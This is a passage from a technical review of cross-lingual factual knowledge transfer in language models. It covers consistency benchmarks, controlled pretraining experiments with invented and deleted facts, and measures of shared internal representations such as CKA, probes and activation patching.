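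Piratla and colleagues also found that models agreed across languages more often when they were confident in the source language. This fits the scattered-answer account, but the confident answers may also be about better-known facts that appear in more languages. On ECLeKTic, however, they found that the number of languages in which a name appears on the web was a poor predictor of the number of languages in which the model answered correctly.

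### What the 12-point gain measures

The gain of up to 12 points that Piratla and colleagues report for their methods came from putting five translations of a question into a single prompt and asking for one answer, not from voting. The table shows the effect on overall success and on the gap between source and target accuracy, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Overall success | With five translations | Gap | Gap with five translations |
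|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

Every model improved, but DeepSeek-R1 gained far more than the others. It did just as well, at 36.2, when it translated the question into English first, so much of its problem may have been understanding questions in other languages. The source accuracies vary by about 2.5 points between measurements, so the smaller changes in the gap are uncertain.

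Piratla and colleagues see these gains as support for the scattered-answer account, since several versions of a question should make the answer more consistent. But the translations also add information. They may spell a name in a way the model recognises, and names accounted for most of the loss in Gemini 2.0 models. Piratla and colleagues left out translations in the source language's script to avoid revealing the original name, but a Hindi name written in Latin letters could still help. The translations also came from the dataset, and an ordinary user wouldn't have them.

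Some of the remaining errors come from mistranslated test questions. One question asked when the Sarwadharma inscription was issued, but the Japanese version asked when it was published. A Chinese question translated the name of the Rock Basement festival as "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly when given the original name.

### When two answers can both be right

Closed-book tests treat a different answer in another language as a failure, but the question may mean something different in that language. A Hebrew question about "Survivor" most naturally refers to the Israeli version of the television programme, while an English speaker may mean the American one. A model that named a different winner in each language could therefore be right both times, so Goldman and colleagues' annotators rewrote such questions to name the Israeli adaptation.

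Sources in different languages can also disagree. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models choose between such sources. The documents are in the prompt, so it doesn't test recall. Each prompt contained an English Wikipedia article and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and only the language of the question changed. The questions covered events after each model's training data ended, and the researchers kept only those that the model couldn't answer without the documents.

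In one setting, the fact was missing from the English article but present in the article in the other language. The five closed models, including GPT-5.5, found it about equally often whichever language the question was in. Three open models with 8 billion parameters found it 12 to 18 points less often when asked in English. These differences reflect errors, because the answer was available and nothing in the English article contradicted it.

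In the other setting, GPT-5.6 Terra changed the fact in the English article. For instance, a Chinese article placed a Scottish train derailment near Stonehaven, while the altered English one placed it near Inverness. Models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Averaged over the eight models, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English. The preference remained when the researchers put the altered fact in the non-English article instead.

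A model that answers "Stonehaven" in Chinese and "Inverness" in English has read both articles correctly, but it fails to tell either user that the articles disagree. Ki and colleagues argue that when the available evidence doesn't settle which account is right, a model should point out the conflict in every language.

Something similar could happen without a passage if a model learned different versions of a fact from different languages. The invented-facts study tested this by fine-tuning models on one answer in a high-resource language and a contradictory answer in a low-resource one. When GPT-4o-mini learned one version in English and another in Turkmen, it answered 90% of questions in Danish with the English version. Models generally favoured the version from the high-resource language, whether they learned the facts through fine-tuning or were given them in the prompt. Such a model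 would look consistent across languages only because it had discarded one of the two versions.

Ki and colleagues nearly removed the preference by fine-tuning the three open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between question languages fell from 63.0 points to 1.5. But the training rewarded models for giving the original fact regardless of the question's language, and didn't teach them to mention that the documents disagreed.

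## Training experiments that control which language a fact appears in

A model that correctly answers a Persian question about which city Albert Einstein died in may have learned the fact in English and transferred it. It may also have learned the fact from Persian text, or guessed an American city because it associates Einstein with the United States. The answer is the same in all three cases, so a score in a second language cannot show transfer by itself. ECLeKTic draws each fact from a single language's Wikipedia, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

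Counting how often a fact appears in each language only partly shows whether a model learned it in that language or transferred it from another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through pretraining and found that recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, whatever the language. The model also recalled some facts that were rare in a language other than English, which the paper attributes mainly to transfer from English. But counts can miss facts stated in unusual words, so the model may have learned some of these facts directly in that language. In September 2026, two research groups published experiments that controlled the training data instead, one by adding invented facts and the other by deleting real ones.

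### Invented facts at known doses

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues pretrained models on text that was half English and half Arabic or Russian, and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and language, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts in the style of news items, advertisements or forum replies. The team also prepared five four-option multiple-choice questions per fact in each language and kept them out of the training data. Each language spelled the invented names in its own script, so the Arabic name of the spice shared no tokens with the English one.

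The team split the facts into 16 groups of 128. A fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and each group had a different combination of the two counts. Some facts, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English.

Because the doses are known, we can compare what one text in each language is worth. For a given fact, let n_A and n_B be the number of times it appeared in languages A and B, and let y_A be the model's accuracy on the questions about it in language A. Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight line over all the facts:

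$$y_A = \alpha + \beta_A n_A + \beta_B n_B + \varepsilon$$

Here α is the accuracy that the line predicts for a fact the model has never seen, and ε is the error. β_A is the accuracy gained from one more text in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one more text in the other language. The score, called cross-lingual equivalence, is their ratio:

$$CL_{eq} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

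A score of 100% means that a text in the other language helps the model as much as one in the question's own language, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. The team averaged the scores for the two directions. A better model learns more from text in any language, so dividing by β_A separates transfer from general ability, much as Turc and colleagues' ratio does for task scores.

The English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters had a β_A of 0.00049 and a β_B of 0.0000031 on English questions. A thousand English texts about a fact therefore raised accuracy by 49 percentage points, and a thousand Arabic texts raised it by 0.3 points. The score in this direction is 0.3/49, or about 0.6%.

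Averaged over both directions, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model reached 5.9%. Gaber and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models share somewhat more between languages, but the evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes 5.9%. The interval also reflects only the variation between facts, since the team trained each model once.

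The straight line is a crude fit. Accuracy rises steeply over the first few hundred texts and levels off at around 1,000, so the line predicts 49% accuracy on facts the model has never seen. An English-only model without any exposure scored about 34%. The team also fitted a curve that levels off:

$$y_A = a \log\left(n_A + \lambda n_B + 1\right) + b$$

In this version, λ is the number of texts in the question's language that one text in the other language can replace. It was 0.0015 for English and Arabic, so 1,000 texts in the other language had about the same effect as one or two in the question's language. The curve fits better, but Gaber and colleagues prefer the line because changes in a, b and λ can offset one another, which makes λ hard to estimate. Both methods rank the main conditions in nearly the same order, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages.

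### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in many ways, including script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these could block transfer. To isolate one cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. The vocabulary had 65,536 tokens, so if "spice" was token 500 in the first copy, it was token 66,036 in the second. The grammar, meanings and word frequencies were identical. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) had used a similar method, shifting the character codes of English Wikipedia to create a language called Fake-English.

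The score for the two copies of English was −2.6%, and −1.5% at 7 billion parameters. Small negative scores are noise around zero. The score was −0.1% even when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. Giving the copies separate tokens was enough to keep a fact learned in one from helping in the other.

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns in training. In the two-copy model, the embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall arrangement, and a single linear transformation brought the embeddings of many matching tokens close together. Without that transformation, the two embeddings of "spice" were no more alike than those of unrelated words.

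The team then made the copies share part of each embedding. The score was 8.6% with 20% shared, 82.7% with 50%, and 95.8% with 90%. When matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could change during training, the score was 78.6%. Fully sharing the embeddings of only the most frequent 2% of tokens gave 59.9%, probably because those tokens make up half of all running text.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, ran a similar experiment with up to eight copies of English and models of up to about a billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they recalled facts. Models trained on more copies took longer to predict text equally well, and in one case a model needed five times as many steps with eight copies as with one. Adding examples that repeated a text in two copies, like a translation, usually didn't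 help, although the models learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly. It did help with eight copies, but only when these examples made up a large share of the data. Howe and Wingate could not explain why the number of copies mattered.

Models may share less between two languages when their training text is split evenly. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English. With a 50/50 split, the model predicted each copy worse than a model trained on that copy's half of the data alone. With a 90/10 split, it predicted the rarer copy as well as a model trained on twice as much text in that copy. Most large models are trained mainly on English, so they may share more between languages than Gaber and colleagues' evenly split models do. However, when Schäfer and colleagues repeated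 the comparison with English and French, they could not establish that the imbalance caused the sharing.

### Arabic in English words

If separate tokens are the obstacle, merging them should help real languages too. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English word from a large dictionary and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. A sentence meaning "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". If two Arabic words had the same translation, they added a number to one, as in "dog1", so that a program could turn the text back into Arabic. The table gives CL_eq with the original script and with this word-by-word translation.

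| Language pair | Parameters | Original script | Word-by-word translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English–Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English–Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The small English–Arabic model's gain of 11.7 points (95% interval 7.5 to 16.1) is clearly larger than the noise between facts. The model was also trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents, because translated text took about 30% more tokens and the token budget was fixed.

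Two controls show that the tokens must share their meaning. The score fell to 3.0% when the team shuffled the dictionary, so that Arabic words became unrelated English words, and was −0.3% when they only respelled the Arabic in Latin letters. The dictionary probably lacks invented names such as Arqous, so these would have reached the model in Latin letters, perhaps resembling their English spelling, which could have raised the original score. Respelling alone did not help, though it might when the surrounding words are translated.

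Most of the gap remains after translation. Tying the embeddings of the two English copies brought the score close to 100%, while merging Arabic into English tokens brought it to 12.6%. The curved fit gives only 0.49%, so 1,000 texts in one language have about the same effect as five in the other. Separate tokens are therefore enough to block fact sharing in these models, but they can't fully explain the Arabic result. Differences in grammar and a dictionary that ignores context probably contribute.

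### Deleting facts from the Persian data

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) worked with real facts. They took a 572-million-parameter model pretrained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to limit forgetting. Before this second stage, they deleted chosen facts from the Persian text. Their set has 500 facts of 20 kinds, such as capitals, birthplaces and musicians' instruments; 114 concern subjects from the Persian-speaking world and 386 concern subjects known worldwide.

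The researchers compared several ways of changing the Persian data. The lightest deleted only sentences that contained both the subject and the answer (for example, Einstein and Princeton), which removed 0.6% of the tokens. A stricter version deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, which removed 8.5%. Another replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name but left out the fact. As a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of text at random while keeping every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer.

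To test a fact, they put the right answer and four wrong ones into the same sentence and checked which version the model gave the highest probability, averaging over five sentences. The easy wrong answers were drawn at random from other facts of the same kind. A model could often reject these by associating a Persian name with Iranian cities. The hard wrong answers were close to the right one. For a capital, they included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. The table gives results with hard wrong answers. The transfer score is Persian accuracy on the facts the model got right in English, and the last column is Persian accuracy on the facts it got wrong in English.

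| Persian training data | Persian accuracy | Transfer score | Accuracy on facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| All text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences deleted | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Subject-and-answer sentences deleted | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with the subject deleted | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Subject sentences replaced | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

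When only the sentences with both subject and answer were deleted, the model still got 30.1% of the facts it didn't know in English right in Persian, so it had probably learned some of them from neighbouring sentences. Deleting every mention of the subject lowered this to 24.4%, about the level of the model that had never been trained on Persian. Random deletions left accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop comes from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text.

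The transfer score of 39.9% has to be read against what a model can score without the facts. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%, but the English-only model reached 26.0% on the Persian test, which makes 26% the more realistic floor. Suppose the model carries over a share k of the facts it got right in English and performs at the floor on the rest. Then:

$$0.399 = k + 0.26\,(1 - k), \quad\text{so}\quad k \approx 0.19$$

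By this rough estimate, about a fifth of the facts transferred. Some of the correct English answers were also lucky guesses, and correcting for these raises the share to about a quarter. The transfer score is based on 258 facts, so its standard error is about 3 points, and the score is above the floor by more than chance would explain.

Some facts might be easy to guess in both languages, which would raise the transfer score without any transfer. The English-only model, which serves as a check, did 3.4 points better in Persian on facts it got right in English than on those it got wrong. For the model trained without the subjects, the difference was 15.5 points, so most of it must come from the Persian training. When the wrong answers were easy to rule out, that model's transfer score rose to 49.9%, which shows how much an easy test can inflate the score.

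Transfer was also better for subjects mentioned often in the English data. The transfer score was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. The Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 English mentions and a transfer score of 25.0%, compared with 41.5% for the others. But the model got only about 24 of the Persian-related facts right in English, so the 25.0% is based on about six transferred facts.

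The strictest deletion may also make the task harder than intended. If Persian text never mentions Einstein, the model has to recognise a spelling of his name that it has never seen. Piratla and colleagues' experiment with restored names showed that unfamiliar spellings matter a lot in larger models. The neutral sentences kept the names in the Persian data, but accuracy fell by 4.4 points. However, when Oji and colleagues worded the test as questions and answers, the model trained on neutral sentences did 2.9 points better than the one trained without the names. Their experiment therefore doesn't settle how much of the loss comes from spelling.

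We can't compare the 39.9% directly with Gaber and colleagues' near-zero scores, because CL_eq measures the value of a single text and the transfer score measures the share of facts a model can recall. The invented facts also appeared far less often, at most 1,000 times in a language, while many of Oji and colleagues' subjects appeared more than 100,000 times in English. A fact repeated that often could carry over even if each text helped very little in the other language.

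### Documents that mix languages

Shao and colleagues controlled whether two languages appeared in the same document, not which facts appeared in each language. Deleting the few documents that contained two languages badly hurt translation but not performance on MLQA's mixed pairs. The effect on XQuAD was different. The table shows what happened when the team put back only some of the deleted documents. About 14% of the deleted documents contained a text and its translation, and 72% switched between languages without translating, as forum posts often do.

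| Training text | Translation score | XQuAD, mixed pairs | MLQA, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 | 27.5 | 23.2 |
| Translated documents put back | 20.2 | 31.7 | 22.1 |
| Language-switching documents put back | 12.4 | 29.5 | 19.7 |

Unlike the test that Rajaee and Monz used, the XQuAD test has the passage in one language and both the question and the expected answer in the other, so a model has to translate the answer as well as find it. In MLQA, it can copy the answer from the passage. The drop on XQuAD could therefore come from losing the ability to translate, which would also explain why scores recovered with the translated documents. But the changes on both tests are only a few points, and the team trained one model for each language pair and type of training text, so the changes could also be noise.

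The models' internal encodings fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues compared encodings to check how often a word or sentence's closest match in the other language was its translation. Deleting the mixed documents lowered this rate, measured halfway through the model, from 68.7% to 55.1% for words but only from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences. Matching sentences may be enough to find an answer in a passage, while translation needs the right words.

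Artificially mixing languages in training text has produced conflicting results. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, used a language model to insert switches between English, Dutch and Chinese into a corpus of 100 million words. Training on this text brought the encodings of translations closer together, especially between languages with different scripts, and raised scores on a set of tests designed for models trained on little data. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports a general benefit for English and Dutch, but its English and Chinese models trained on mixed text did worse than an ordinary bilingual model.

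Mixing languages within documents did little to spread facts between English and Arabic. Gaber and colleagues replaced up to half of the words in up to 60% of the documents with their translations, and CL_eq never exceeded 2.2%. The same treatment raised CL_eq to 71.8% for the two copies of English. The researchers left the texts about the invented facts unmixed, so the facts had to spread through links the model had learned from other text. Such links seem to form more easily between languages with similar words and grammar.

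### Facts and reading skill

The models in these experiments are small. Shao and colleagues' models have 1.35 billion parameters, and only Gaber and colleagues trained one as large as 7 billion. The fact experiments cover English and three languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, while Shao and colleagues tested question answering only with German and Spanish. A language pair that shares many word pieces, such as English and Dutch, might well score higher on CL_eq.

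These experiments mostly test stored facts, which is the bigger limit for question answering. MLQA and XQuAD supply the fact in the passage, and the model needs the skill of finding it. That skill can transfer when facts do not. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* found that models transferred tasks even when the two languages shared no word pieces, and that removing the overlap reduced performance very little. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) likewise found that the amount of shared vocabulary accounted for only a few points of performance. In the two copies of English, however, separate tokens reduced the sharing of facts to zero.

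Gaber and colleagues' results also show that something other than facts was shared between the languages. Training on Arabic as well as English made the model slightly better at predicting English text, although it could hardly use facts from one language in the other. Its perplexity on English was 19.53, compared with 20.51 for a model trained only on the English half of the data (lower is better).

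Not every skill transfers well, either. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had three small models play simple games such as tic-tac-toe against themselves, with each side using a different language. English was the strongest language on average and Hebrew one of the weakest, though the boards and rules were the same. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, one model scored 82.4% in English and between 76.9% and 79.2% in seven other languages, while another scored 84.1% in English and 65.4% in Malay. These models had probably seen text in all eight languages, so the scores measure how much a skill varies across languages but not how much of it came from English.

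None of these studies tests fact transfer and task transfer in the same model. Schäfer and colleagues came closest to testing task transfer when they fine-tuned their two-copy models on English language-understanding tasks in the main copy and tested them in the other, where accuracy rose as the split became more uneven. Researchers could fine-tune Gaber and colleagues' evenly split model on SQuAD in one copy, then test it within and across the copies. This would show whether a model with a CL_eq near zero can still match a question to a passage written in different tokens.

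## What the gap does and does not show about shared representations

In the model that learned two copies of English, the two copies' embeddings had a similar overall arrangement, but a fact learned in one copy did not help in the other. Whether that model has a shared representation depends on which of three properties researchers mean by the term, and each property needs its own test.

A model has similar geometry across languages if, when it encodes two English sentences close together, it also encodes their German translations close together, though possibly in a different part of its internal space. Aligned coordinates are a stricter property, because the same information must lie along the same directions in both languages, so that a simple classifier (a probe) trained on English encodings also works on German ones. Causal use means that the model itself computes with the common encoding,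 so that changing it changes the output in either language.

Two languages can have the same geometry but different coordinates. Suppose a model encodes each sentence as two numbers. "The droplets freeze" is (1, 0) and "the droplets melt" is (−1, 0), while their German translations are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two sentences are 2 apart in both languages, so the geometry is identical. A probe trained on the English pair relies on the first number, which is 0 for both German sentences, so it cannot tell them apart. Rotating the German encodings a quarter turn clockwise would make the probe work.

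### Measuring geometry

Many of these studies measure geometry with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take some sentences and their translations, and let X and Y hold the encodings in the two languages, with one row per sentence and each column shifted to average zero. In its linear form,

$$CKA(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the droplet example it is 4/(2 × 2) = 1, because rotating one set of encodings leaves CKA unchanged. CKA therefore can't detect whether coordinates are aligned.

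Unrelated encodings also score above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of values in each encoding and n is the number of sentences. Reporting only the highest score from many pairs of layers raises it further. They recommend shuffling the sentence pairings many times and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones.

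With that correction, much of the CKA evidence that image and text models converge as they grow disappeared, though the models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the correction itself could have removed the trend, because its threshold depends on the largest score from random pairings. This dispute is about image and text models, not languages, but it shows that conclusions about shared representations can depend on the choice of measure and baseline.

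### Measuring coordinates and use

To test whether two languages share coordinates, a researcher trains a probe on encodings from one language and tests it on the other without retraining. Zero-shot transfer resembles this test, since the layer that marks answers is trained on English encodings and then applied to German ones. But fine-tuning usually changes the encodings too, so a transfer score is a looser test than a probe.

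A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses it. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an internal encoding from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, transferred word encodings between single-word translation prompts in Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked for "lemon" to be translated from French to Chinese. When the researchers replaced the encoding of "lemon" with that of "book" from a German-to-Italian prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "book".

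They then averaged the encodings of "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word. If each language had its own encoding of the concept, the model should have been unable to translate the average. Several other models behaved the same way, which is good evidence that models causally use shared representations, at least for simple words.

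There is similar evidence for grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions learned on a construction in one language also worked in other languages, with effects well above those of controls.

Finding the same feature active in several languages is much weaker evidence. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's encodings into thousands of features, each active on few inputs. They found 22 features in Gemma 2 that were active as the model began to translate, across four combinations of prompt, source and target language.

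The researchers doubled each feature or set it to zero and measured translation quality. Only one feature appeared to control translation. Doubling it raised quality by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language settings they tried, and setting it to zero lowered quality in all of them. In Gemma 3, too, only one of 22 recurring features worked this way.

### Internal similarity and transfer

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) argued early on in *First Align, then Predict* that similarity between a model's internal representations of different languages explains transfer between them. They replaced the pretrained weights in two of mBERT's twelve layers with random ones, fine-tuned the model in one language, and tested it in that language and others.

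After Muller and colleagues reset layers 1 and 2, the English-trained model's score on parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) fell by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 in other languages. Resetting layers 11 and 12 lowered the English score by 0.09 points and raised the score in the other languages by 1.00. They concluded that the lower layers align the representations of different languages and the upper layers do the task regardless of language.

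The CKA results were consistent with this. Similarity between English and Russian rose to about 78% by layer 5 and then declined. Across languages, higher similarity went with better transfer, with rank correlations of 0.76 for parsing, 0.75 for part-of-speech tagging and 0.47 for named entity recognition. The paper describes these as correlations with the transfer gap. Those should be negative, because a smaller gap means better transfer, so the reported figures are presumably absolute values.

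The reset experiment, however, does not show whether the old layers had aligned Russian with English or had simply learned to read Russian. The new lower layers learn only from the fine-tuning examples, which are all in English, so they would handle Russian badly in either case. As a control, Muller and colleagues tested the model on English text from other domains, where the reset lowered parsing scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points, compared with 5.8 to 7.9 in French. Both explanations predict a larger drop in other languages, so the control does not distinguish between them.

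Five years later, *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* found a similar link for examples in a prompt. The study gave six models with up to 4 billion parameters four solved examples in one language and a test item in another, across seven tasks and 18 languages. Last-layer CKA between the two languages predicted the scores much better than linguistic similarity, which had no consistent relationship with them.

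Some of this link could come from how well a model handles the test language. The study standardised scores within each task and model but not by test language, and a language with plenty of training text probably has both high scores and encodings close to those of other languages. CKA is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why English was among the best test languages but among the worst languages for the examples. None of the tasks was extractive question answering.

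A stronger test is to increase alignment and see whether transfer improves. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained the base version of XLM-R further on translations in four language pairs. One objective pulled the representations of translated sentences together, and another did the same for translated words. They then trained each model on an English task and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows accuracy on topic classification, with ranges over the four pairs.

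| Alignment objective | Change when all layers learned the task (88 before) | Change when only the final classifier learned it (72 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| Words | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |

The sentence objective helped a great deal when only the final classifier was trained, which amounts to cross-language probing. When all the layers were trained, scores were much higher overall, but the benefit vanished. Veitsman and colleagues found that the weight changes that improve alignment were often nearly unrelated to those that improve the task, and that similarity measures did not reliably predict the effect on the task. Pulling translations together could also make sentence encodings better suited to topic classification in every language, which may explain some of the gains in the last column.

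### The same geometry in separate models

Two models can have similar representations even when each has learned only one language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared single-language models with different vocabularies, weights and training texts. On translated sentences, the last layers of two such models had an average CKA of 0.78 over 36 language pairs, against 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. A high CKA score inside a multilingual model therefore can't show that the model has connected its languages.

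Zhou and colleagues then looked for the rotation W that brings one model's encodings closest to the other's:

$$\min_{W}\ \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad W^\top W = I$$

After a rotation W was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs, the nearest encoding in the other model was the correct translation for 88.7% of held-out sentences, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

The rotated encodings also worked inside the other model. The researchers gave the German model a sentence about one country's capital and patched in the English model's rotated encoding of a different country. In 85% of cases, the capital of the patched-in country became more likely. The German model's own encodings had this effect 98% of the time, and random encodings about half the time. Without the rotation, English encodings did worse than chance. These figures count any rise in probability, which is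 easier to achieve than a changed answer.

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) accounts for this pattern. It assumes that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, in which all languages share the abstract content at the top but differ in the words and local grammar at the bottom. The researchers generated artificial languages with this structure and trained small models to predict the next token.

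Good prediction requires working out the upper levels, so the models developed similar geometry in their middle layers. This happened whether one model learned both languages or separate models learned one each. But a probe trained on one language worked in the other only if the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two. Let ε be the chance that any part of a sentence appears in the other language, and P the number of training sentences. The cross-lingual signal is then proportional to εP, so the amount of data needed for aligned coordinates is

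$$P_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

A model with a tenth as much mixing needs ten times as much data. With no mixing, extra data made the geometry more similar but never aligned the coordinates.

The artificial languages have no words in common, whereas real languages share names, numerals and often an alphabet, which may also supply a signal. The training experiments on real languages only partly fit the theory. Removing mixed-language documents badly hurt translation but had little effect on MLQA pairs whose question and context are in different languages, and adding artificially mixed documents barely improved the transfer of facts between English and Arabic.

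Representations can still differ after a good rotation. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models on English alone or on English plus one of eight other languages. It aligned pairs of models on 3,000 common English words, then compared 1,000 other English concepts along contrasts such as red versus white. Adding a second language moved these concepts more than changing the random seed did. On average, the shift was largest in the middle layers, where multilingual models usually encode translations most similarly.

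### When encodings of the same fact unite

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when a model comes to encode a fact the same way in two languages. They trained models with about 2 million parameters on the birth and death dates and places of invented people. The two "languages" were separate sets of sentence templates, but names, cities and years were written the same way in both.

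All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had learned them, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. A within-language test would have ranked them as equals. Blum and colleagues explained the differences with a unification score. If X and Y are a model's encodings of the same fact in the two languages, it is

$$\text{unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

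where sim is the average cosine similarity. A score near 1 means that a change of language alters the encoding no more than a change of wording does. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall in the other language. However, the runs also differed in how many facts appeared in both languages, which itself improved recall, so the correlation alone doesn't show that unified encodings caused the improvement.

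The experiments on the training data are more informative. The model tended to encode languages separately when the language was easy to recognise and helped it guess the answer. For example, Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does. When the team added facts that evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages, recall across languages improved. Recall was worse than in this balanced version when they added the same facts in the language where each value was already more common. Splitting text into characters instead of words also helped, and it made the languages harder to tell apart.

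This may explain why the two copies of English shared no facts even when they contained the same documents. Every token identified its copy, which ruled out half the vocabulary for the next token. Blum and colleagues' languages differed less, because the answers were spelled the same in every language.

### Small gaps without a shared encoding

A small gap can come from a shared representation, but also from repeated words, from names and numerals that two languages share, or from the model learning a fact separately in each language. Oji and colleagues tried to rule out the last of these explanations.

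The size of the gap also depends on which questions are asked. One of Blum and colleagues' models recalled both years and cities perfectly within a language, but across languages it recalled only years perfectly. A test with questions only about years would have shown no gap for this model.

Translation inside the model is harder to rule out. Researchers look for it with the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to the encodings in earlier layers to show which word they are closest to. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) checks whether, for example, "vegetables" appears in earlier layers before Llama 3.1 70B completes a Dutch sentence with "groenten". English words appeared this way most often in Gemma 2 27B and less often in the more multilingual Aya 23 35B. Some of the effect comes from words such as "water", which English and Dutch spell the same way.

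*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) suggests a different interpretation of such results for Llama 2. The model may work with concepts that are closer to English words than to words in other languages, without translating anything. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found mostly English words in Llama 2's middle layers, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German in BLOOM's. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's.

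Scores can't separate these accounts. If XLM-R had to go through English, pairing a Hindi question with a Chinese passage should lower the score about as much as the Hindi-English and English-Chinese pairings combined. On XQuAD, XLM-R's average drop in score from mismatched languages was exactly twice as large for pairs without English as for pairs with it, and InfoXLM's was about twice as large. But we would expect the same doubling if English merely lay in the middle of the other languages. mBERT's drop was less than a third larger for pairs without English, which fits neither account well.

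A small transfer gap shows that what the model learned about marking answers works in both languages. It may not show much about word meanings, since XLM-R had a small transfer gap but scored much lower on mixed pairs. XLM-R may have aligned the coordinates needed to mark an answer next to matching words better than it aligned the words themselves.

### Large gaps despite a shared encoding

A large gap does not necessarily mean that a model lacks shared representations. mBERT's gap on MLQA shrank after a little training on mixed-language pairs, so much of it probably came from the unfamiliar format.

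Scattered answers, which Piratla and colleagues found on ECLeKTic, are another cause of the gap. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers to each factual question from four models and found their behaviour across languages systematically unstable. A disagreement between languages is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's answers differ within one language. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 answers per mathematics problem and language from Qwen 2.5 7B and found higher agreement within a language than across languages.

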